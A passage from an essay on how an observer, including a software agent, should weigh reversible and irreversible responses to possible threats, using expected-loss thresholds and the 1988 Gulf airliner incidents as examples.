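Telling an agent to move can create danger too. In June 1988, an American warship in the Gulf ordered a British Airways flight landing at Dubai to turn. When the pilots obeyed, they had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

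### Steps that can be undone

A reversible step lets the observer protect itself before it is sure. A shop's agent that suspects fraud can hold an order for an hour instead of banning the customer, and guards can send someone to look at a drone before trying to bring it down.

Suppose again that a wrongful act causes a loss of 100 and a miss causes a loss of 50. The observer also has a reversible option, which causes a loss of 10 if the actor is harmless. If the actor is hostile, the loss is 20, because the option prevents most of the damage but not all. The reversible option is best when the probability of hostility is between 25% and 82%. Below 25%, the observer should do nothing, and above 82% it should take the stronger action.

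Without the milder, reversible option, the confidence threshold for attacking was 67%. Having that option raises the threshold, so an observer that considers only attacking or doing nothing will attack in cases where it should have held back.

A step the observer can reverse may still alarm the actor. Aiming a targeting radar at an aircraft does no damage, but a military pilot who detects it may expect a missile. As with the cars that probe other drivers, the observer has to consider the actor's likely reaction when judging how much harm a step could do.

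### Does caution paralyse the observer or invite attack?

Crowe objected in his review that commanders in combat rarely have time to resolve every conflict in the evidence, and that a captain who waits for certainty may lose the ship. Hostile actors can also exploit a cautious observer, for example by flying in an airline corridor if they know that a warship's crew never fires on aircraft there.

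An unsure observer can set a deadline to limit the risk of paralysis. It can work out in advance the last moment at which defending itself would still be effective, and until then run the checks most likely to change its decision. At the deadline, it applies its threshold for acting to whatever it knows. If missing a real threat would be catastrophic, that threshold is low, and the observer will act despite considerable doubt.

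Exploitation is harder to prevent, because an attacker can copy most of the signs of innocence. The investigators pointed out that any aircraft can send a civilian transponder code. But treating every possible imitation as an attack would be disastrous in a busy area. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre near the Gulf in a week that July. If warships had wrongly fired on one in 10,000 such flights, they would have attacked an airliner about every six weeks.

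A better response is to look for behavior that would hinder an attacker who copied it. The investigators recommended that airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a warship's crew would be unlikely to consider them a threat. An F-14 pilot could fly that high too, but would have to come within two nautical miles of a ship to bomb it, and 25,000 feet is about four nautical miles up. The pilot would have to descend first, which an airliner on its normal route would not do, so the crew would have evidence of an attack. Altitude is a weaker safeguard against an aircraft with long-range missiles, which can attack without descending.
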